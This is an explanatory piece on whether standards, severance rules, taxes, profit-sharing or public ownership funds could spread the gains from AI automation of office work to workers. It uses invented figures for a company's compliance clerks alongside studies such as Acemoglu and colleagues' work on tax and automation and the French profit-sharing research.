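The best-known AI standard for companies is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. It requires an organisation to set an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess risks and effects on individuals and society, choose safeguards, audit itself and correct problems. Companies adopt it voluntarily and can pay an outside auditor to certify them. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework the same year. It is also voluntary, and groups similar work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

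A bank that used either document for its sanctions checks would ask how often the AI clears a genuine match, who reviews doubtful cases and what happens after a mistake. This can slow automation, since careful testing takes time and people have to do the checking. NIST also includes lost economic opportunity among the possible harms to people, so a company could record job losses as a risk. But neither document requires a company to pay anyone, so the clerks' company could meet ISO/IEC 42001 in full and still give its entire $1.2m to the owners.

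Some voluntary guidance addresses the sharing of gains. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil-society groups, published *Guidelines for AI and Shared Prosperity* in 2023, with a questionnaire for assessing how an AI system will affect jobs. In 2024 the US Department of Labor advised employers to consider sharing productivity gains from AI with workers, in guidance written under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Neither document set a minimum share or gave workers a way to claim one.

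An older reporting standard would be more useful for tracking where a company's money goes. The Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards many large companies use for sustainability reports, asks companies to publish how much of their revenue goes to operating costs, employees, shareholders and lenders, governments and communities, and how much they retain. At the clerks' company, such a report would show employees' pay falling from $8.0m to $6.72m while the amount left for owners, before tax, rose from $4.0m to $4.58m. It would not prove that AI caused the change, but a union could use it in pay talks without asking the company to admit anything about AI.

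### Do such rules slow useful change?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both Senate bills because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The International Center for Law & Economics, a US research group, opposes new mandates more broadly. It argues that studies show AI making workers faster without widespread job losses, and that nobody knows how large the eventual effects will be. It says governments should enforce existing laws and help people retrain instead of restricting a technology that is still changing.

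The evidence is too thin to justify banning AI from offices, but that is no reason to avoid collecting better evidence. One study the group cites, by the Budget Lab at Yale, is also less reassuring than it looks, because Meng and Chen found that similar data could not rule out two to three million lost jobs. A reporting rule that covered unfilled vacancies could narrow that uncertainty. New York's experience does support the group's case in one respect, since a badly designed reporting rule adds paperwork without producing much information.

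The objection is stronger against rules that make dismissal expensive. In *Does Employment Protection Reduce Productivity?* (2007), Autor, Kerr and Kugler studied US states whose courts had given workers more protection against wrongful dismissal. Fewer people moved in and out of jobs, fewer new companies started, and productivity appeared to fall once the researchers accounted for equipment. Companies also used more capital per worker, so job protection may encourage employers to buy machines instead of hiring. Makridis and Johnston likewise found that AI exposure brought more new jobs in states where people changed jobs often.

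But some of the automation that such rules prevent isn't worth having, because workers would lose more than companies would save. In the earlier example from Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, AI saves a company $4.50 for each hour of a compliance clerk's work, while the clerk loses $10.50 an hour by moving to a lower-paid job. Over a 2,000-hour year, the company saves $9,000 and the clerk loses $21,000. If the company had to pay the clerk that $21,000 as severance, it would need more than two years to recover the money, and it might keep the clerk.

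If the AI cost $20 an hour instead of $36, the company would save $41,000 a year and recover the same severance payment in about six months. It would still automate the job, and the clerk would receive part of the gain. Severance therefore discourages automation mostly where the saving is small, though it can also make a company hesitate to hire another clerk.

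## Could taxes, profit-sharing or wider ownership spread the gains?

Taxes, like severance pay, affect which jobs are worth automating. A company pays payroll tax on a clerk's salary but not on an AI subscription. In this invented example, the clerk and the AI do the same work equally well, and the employer's payroll tax rate is 8%.

| Invented figures, $ a year | With payroll tax | Without payroll tax |
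|---|---|---|
| Clerk's pay | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | 4,800 | 0 |
| Total cost of the clerk | 64,800 | 60,000 |
| AI contract | 62,000 | 62,000 |
| Cheaper choice | AI, by 2,800 | Clerk, by 2,000 |

Tax on profit doesn't affect the choice between a clerk and AI, because the company can deduct both the salary and the AI fee. Payroll tax matters only when the two costs are close, and AI at $30,000 would be cheaper with or without it. Employers may also pass much of the payroll tax on to workers over time through lower wages, in which case abolishing it would eventually raise pay instead of making clerks cheaper.

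Companies that buy equipment and software get a further tax advantage. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5–33.5%, while the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20% in 2000 to 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall came from rules that let companies deduct more of an asset's cost early.

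The most generous of these rules, which lets companies immediately deduct the full cost of most equipment and software, began to phase out in 2023, but a 2025 law restored it permanently. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates that the law cut the effective tax rate on corporate investment in equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, and in ready-made software from 20.2% to 1.8%. The report uses a different method from Acemoglu and colleagues, so its rates aren't directly comparable with theirs.

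A company that can immediately deduct the $100 it spends on software saves $21 of profit tax at once, at the US rate of 21%. The government has in effect paid 21% of the cost, and it later collects 21% of the return, so the company's percentage return is the same as with no profit tax. If the company borrows the money, it can deduct the interest too. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) puts the effective tax rate on debt-financed software at −23.3%, which is a subsidy.

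Most back offices rent their AI, so these tax deductions go first to the companies that own the data centres. Unless the deductions make AI cheaper to rent, they don't encourage a bank to replace its clerks.

### Taxing automation, or taxing work less

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that the US could raise a given revenue with the least loss of welfare by taxing labour at about 18% and capital at about 27%. It currently taxes labour more heavily than capital. They favour a lower rate on labour because problems in the job market already keep employment too low. Moving to these rates would raise employment by 4.0% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points, but the welfare gain would be small, equal to 0.38% of consumption.

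If the government can't change those rates, they recommend a 10.15% tax on automation. It would apply only to machines that do tasks people are relatively good at, and not to a faster server for work that servers already do. Companies would automate a task only if this cut its cost by more than 10.15%. In the example above, AI saves 4.3%, so the clerk would keep the job. They estimate that the tax would raise employment by 1.14% and the labour share by 1.93 points. Their optimal rates would raise employment more but the labour share less.

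Companies that automate would pay the tax, but they would probably pass part of it on to customers through higher prices. Companies could also easily avoid the tax. The same chatbot subscription can help a clerk draft contracts or replace the clerk, so a company could call its AI an assistant and cut staff later. The company could also send the work to a foreign contractor that uses AI.

ITIF (2020) disputed the comparison of tax rates and argued that heavier taxes on machinery would slow wage growth. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that displaced workers, such as supermarket cashiers, can do other productive work. Workers can move to other tasks in Acemoglu and colleagues' model too, but total employment can still fall. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2022) supports only a temporary tax, which would protect people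 who have already trained for routine jobs and end when they retire.

A lower tax on work has the practical advantage that nobody has to decide which software replaces a person. Other taxpayers would have to make up the lost revenue, and some business owners would relabel profit as salary to get the lower rate. A dismissed clerk would benefit only after finding another job.

### A tax on AI use

AI suppliers usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, so a government could tax tokens much as it taxes fuel by the litre. Businesses that use AI would probably pay most of the tax through higher prices. An accountant who uses AI for research would pay at the same rate as a company that replaces its accountants with AI. A company could avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own computers, unless the law covered that too.

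The tax would also raise little compared with what some companies save. At the invented company with 100 clerks, a 10% tax on the $0.4m AI contract would bring in $40,000, or 2.5% of the $1.6m payroll saving.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) finds that a token tax could reduce inequality at first if the government distributed the revenue equally, but that the effect would fade. In the paper's model, AI software becomes abundant while the computers and robots that run it stay scarce, so the owners of the machines collect most of the income. There are already signs of this in Anthropic's accounts, which show that 58 cents of each dollar of revenue went to computing and infrastructure.

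Growiec and colleagues therefore favour taxing the machines, or the income from them. Their survey also covers taxes on electricity, which is easy to measure, and on land, which nobody can move abroad. But income from natural resources is less than 5% of all income, so taxing them could redistribute only a small part of the gain.

### Higher taxes on profit

A profit tax avoids the need to prove how much of the profit came from AI. Raising the rate from 25% to 35% would take another $58,000 of the $580,000 that the clerks' company gained. Owners would pay most of it, but one study cited by Acemoglu and colleagues estimates that workers bear about 35% of US corporate tax. Multinational companies can move profit to low-tax countries, and loss-making AI suppliers may owe nothing.

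*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) examines which taxes could compensate workers whom AI replaces. In the paper's model, people build the AI, so better AI raises the builders' wages and lowers the wages of workers who compete with it. The table applies the paper's formulas to two groups of equal size that both start on $60,000. Productivity is 1 when companies begin to adopt AI, and the builders supply all the AI.

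| AI productivity | Replaceable worker's wage | AI builder's wage | Tax on builders that restores the other wage to $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $60,000 | 0% |
| 2 | $42,400 | $84,900 | 21% |
| 4 | $30,000 | $120,000 | 25% |
| 9 | $20,000 | $180,000 | 22% |

The tax rate needed to offset the other group's losses rises and then falls, because the builders' wages eventually grow much faster than those losses. To keep the two groups' incomes in a fixed ratio instead, the rate has to keep rising.

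When a single company controls AI, a profit tax alone cannot cover workers' losses at first. Those losses begin as soon as companies adopt AI, while the monopolist's profit starts very small. In Jackson and Kanik's simulation, the profit can cover the losses only once productivity reaches about 5.9. Until then, the government also has to tax the builders. Limiting the monopolist's price to the competitive level would leave more income to share.

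The model assumes that taxes don't affect how much people work, so it understates the economic cost of redistribution. Its only owner of capital is the monopolist. Jackson and Kanik note that the same reasoning applies to owners of scarce inputs such as computing equipment, so a real tax would need to cover them too.

### Should governments change the tax base now?

Jackson and Kanik quote OpenAI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in favour of raising more tax from capital or AI companies. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that revenue from taxes on work may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest. Growiec and colleagues report that Korinek and Lockwood favour consumption taxes during the transition, because a constant consumption tax doesn't discourage investment. But poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so they would pay proportionally more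 unless the government gave some of the money back.

In the ITIF paper *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor’s Share of Income*, Long (2026) argues that governments should leave the tax base unchanged and help workers retrain. In Long's model, the United States collects $4.7 trillion in tax when workers receive 57% of income. For revenue to fall below that level, the labour share would have to drop to about 52% within one year. For revenue to remain below it, the share would have to drop to about 21% by the tenth year.

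That is a very easy test for the tax system to pass. Long's figures imply that GDP grows by about 4.5% a year, including inflation. If the government still collected $4.7 trillion after ten years, its revenue would therefore have fallen from 17% of GDP to 11%. But the model overstates the revenue loss because it ignores any tax on the income that moves from workers to owners.

Long also argues that higher taxes on capital would reduce investment and research, but the size of this effect is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service expects the 2025 tax cuts to lower the cost of using capital by 2.3% and to raise investment by only about 1.4%. A profit tax also does little to discourage investment that a company can deduct immediately.

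Tax revenue is a poor guide to whether workers share in the gains. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* describes a scenario in which AI speeds up growth but only the richest fifth of Americans gain directly. Federal debt after thirty years would still be 49 percentage points of GDP lower than otherwise, partly because rich households pay higher tax rates.

### Compulsory profit-sharing in France

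France has required large companies to share profits with their staff since 1967. The payment follows a formula:

payment to staff = ½ × (wage bill ÷ value added) × (net profit − 5% of book equity)

Book equity is the value of the owners' stake as recorded in the company's accounts. The law treats a 5% return on book equity as fair and shares only the profit above that.

Suppose the clerks' company had book equity of $20m and paid 25% tax on its profit. Before it bought the AI, its net profit was $3.0m, so its profit-sharing payment to staff would have been $0.67m. Afterwards, its net profit is $3.435m and the payment is $0.72m. The owners gain $435,000 after tax from the AI, but the payment rises by only about $57,000, because staff get less under the formula when the labour share falls. Each remaining clerk still receives about $2,400 more than before, mainly because twenty fewer people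 share the money.

Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar (2023), in *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms*, studied what happened when France lowered the threshold for mandatory profit-sharing from 100 employees to 50 in 1991. They compared companies with 55–85 employees, which now had to share profits, with smaller companies that remained exempt and larger ones that already shared profits.

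Among companies with profits above the 5% return, the scheme raised employees' share of value added by 1.8 percentage points. The profit share fell by 1.4 points, so owners bore about three quarters of the cost. The government bore the rest through lower corporate tax. Investment did not change significantly. The effect on productivity was close to zero, and several estimates rule out a change of more than 1% in either direction.

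Clerks, manual workers and technicians earned more in total, but managers and engineers did not because their employers held down their base pay. Nimier-David and colleagues think the groups' results differed because minimum wages and collective agreements make lower-paid workers' wages harder to cut. This is encouraging for back-office staff. By contrast, the valuable US patents that Kline and colleagues studied mainly benefited the best-paid quarter of workers.

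Some companies avoided the scheme by staying small. Before the reform, there were 22% more companies with 95–99 employees than expected without the threshold, and this excess disappeared once the threshold moved.

The effects of profit-sharing also depend on which profits are shared. A study of a scheme in Peru, which applies to all after-tax profit instead of only the part above a normal return, found larger falls in investment and productivity. The French results come from 1985–1997, so they don't show how companies would respond if AI made it easier to operate with fewer than 50 people. And profit-sharing pays nothing to people who lose their jobs or work for an unprofitable employer, even if the company that sells the AI is very profitable.

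### Shares for employees and for everyone

Employee ownership gives workers a claim on future profit as well as this year's. If the 80 remaining clerks owned 20% of their company, their part of its $435,000 after-tax gain would be $87,000, or about $1,090 each a year. A dismissed clerk would receive a similar amount only if the plan let people keep their shares when they left. Employees also take a risk, because they could lose their jobs and savings together if the company failed.

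The evidence on whether these schemes raise productivity is mixed. A 2014 study by Kim and Ouimet, cited by Nimier-David and colleagues, found that small US companies tended to become more productive after adopting employee share plans. But those companies chose to adopt them, perhaps because they expected to do well. Earlier studies of voluntary profit-sharing also found productivity gains of 3–5%, while the compulsory French scheme had no effect on productivity.

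A small stake also gives each worker little reason to work harder. If 80 clerks split 5% of a company equally and one of them saves it $1,000, that clerk's part of the saving is about 63 cents. There is therefore a stronger case for employee ownership as a way to share profit than as a way to increase it.

Public funds could reach people whose employers have no shares to give. Growiec and colleagues use the term universal basic capital for plans that give everyone an equal claim on income from capital. Garman proposes that large companies transfer part of their stock to a public fund, which would issue equal "supershares" to everyone. A company's contribution could depend on its domestic sales, so that it couldn't avoid contributing by moving abroad. People could not sell their claims, because ownership would then soon become concentrated again.

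Growiec and colleagues prefer such a fund to taxes followed by cash payments because it changes who owns the machines and because its payments grow automatically with income from capital. But the fund would have to be very large to matter. US GDP is roughly $90,000 per person, and after-tax profits are about 12.4% of GDP. Even if companies paid out every dollar of profit, a fund that received a tenth of it would have only about $1,100 per person each year.

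The government would also have to acquire the shares. If it buys them at market prices with borrowed money, the public gains only if the shares earn more than the interest. If it takes them without payment, current owners bear the cost, as they would under a one-time wealth tax. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from a public fund since 1982, but the state built the fund from oil revenue, so it didn't have to take shares from anyone.

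### Can growth make up for a smaller share?

Workers may need less compensation if AI makes the economy grow much faster. Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?*, a calculation that the economics blog published in September 2026, starts from the fact that labour income equals GDP multiplied by the labour share. Without AI, it assumes that GDP per person grows by 2% a year and workers receive 60%. If AI raises growth to a rate g, workers as a group earn as much after ten years as they would have without AI when

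labour share = 60% × (1.02 ÷ (1 + g))¹⁰

At 5% growth, the share can fall to about 45%. At 10% growth, it can fall to 28%.

The calculation covers three scenarios. If AI replaces only a few tasks and adds little growth, GDP grows by 2.1% a year, the labour share falls to 56.6%, and workers need a transfer of 2.7% of GDP. If AI also creates new work, GDP grows by 4.1% a year, the labour share falls to 51.4%, and workers need no transfer. In the most extreme scenario, AI displaces three quarters of labour income, but GDP grows by 10% a year. The labour share falls to 22.9% of GDP and workers need 28.2%, so the transfer is 5.3% of GDP.

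The result depends heavily on the growth rate. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) describes a survey in which economists and AI experts expected growth of only 3.5% a year even if AI improved extremely fast. The table includes that rate.

| Growth a year | Labour share at which workers break even | Transfer if the share falls to 45% | Transfer if the share falls to 22.9% |
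|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60.0% | 15.0% of GDP | 37.1% of GDP |
| 3.5% | 51.9% | 6.9% of GDP | 29.0% of GDP |
| 5% | 44.9% | None | 22.0% of GDP |
| 10% | 28.2% | None | 5.3% of GDP |

A labour share of 22.9% may be unlikely to occur with slow growth, since AI that could do so much of people's work would probably raise output a lot. A share of 45% with 3.5% growth is easier to imagine, and it would already require a larger transfer than the extreme scenario.

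Marginal Revolution suggests providing part of the compensation by replacing federal payroll taxes, which raise about 6% of GDP, with a broad consumption tax. This would work less well in the extreme scenario, where the labour share falls from 60% to 22.9%, because payroll taxes depend on pay and would raise only about 2.3% of GDP at the same rates. Abolishing them couldn't provide a transfer of 5.3%, and workers would pay part of the new consumption tax.

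The calculation also sets a low standard for sharing, because the transfer only keeps workers from losing income. In the extreme scenario, GDP after ten years is more than twice what it would have been without AI. After the 5.3% transfer, workers' income is the same as it would have been without AI and everyone else's is almost four times what it would have been, so owners still receive nearly the whole gain.

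### When the losses fall on office workers

A total for all workers also hides losses in particular occupations, as Marginal Revolution acknowledges. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, calculates how large these losses could be. It separates workers in "cognitive" occupations (including managers, professionals, sales staff and office staff) from all others.

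In the extreme scenario for 2030, GDP is 32% higher than without AI and the labour share falls from 60% to 45%. Total labour income barely changes, so a calculation based only on that total would show no need for a transfer. But total pay in cognitive occupations is 31% lower, because wages are lower and far fewer people have jobs. Hourly pay in other occupations is about 34% higher, because workers such as builders and electricians become relatively scarce. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its level without AI would take a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly as much as Social Security and Medicare together.

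The rest of the economy could pay for it and still be more than 20% better off. But Korinek and colleagues point out that no country has made transfers on that scale in response to a new technology. Even a transfer that restored the group's total income could miss many of the people who lost out. For example, a payment based on past wages would give nothing to a graduate who couldn't find a first job.

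Compensating workers is harder to afford when AI replaces many people but saves little. In a variant with weaker growth, where companies also can't easily add equipment, GDP is only 7.2% higher than without AI. Protecting cognitive workers' income would then take 84% of the gain. Taxing automation or cutting taxes on work makes the most sense in that case, because preventing some job losses would reduce output only slightly.
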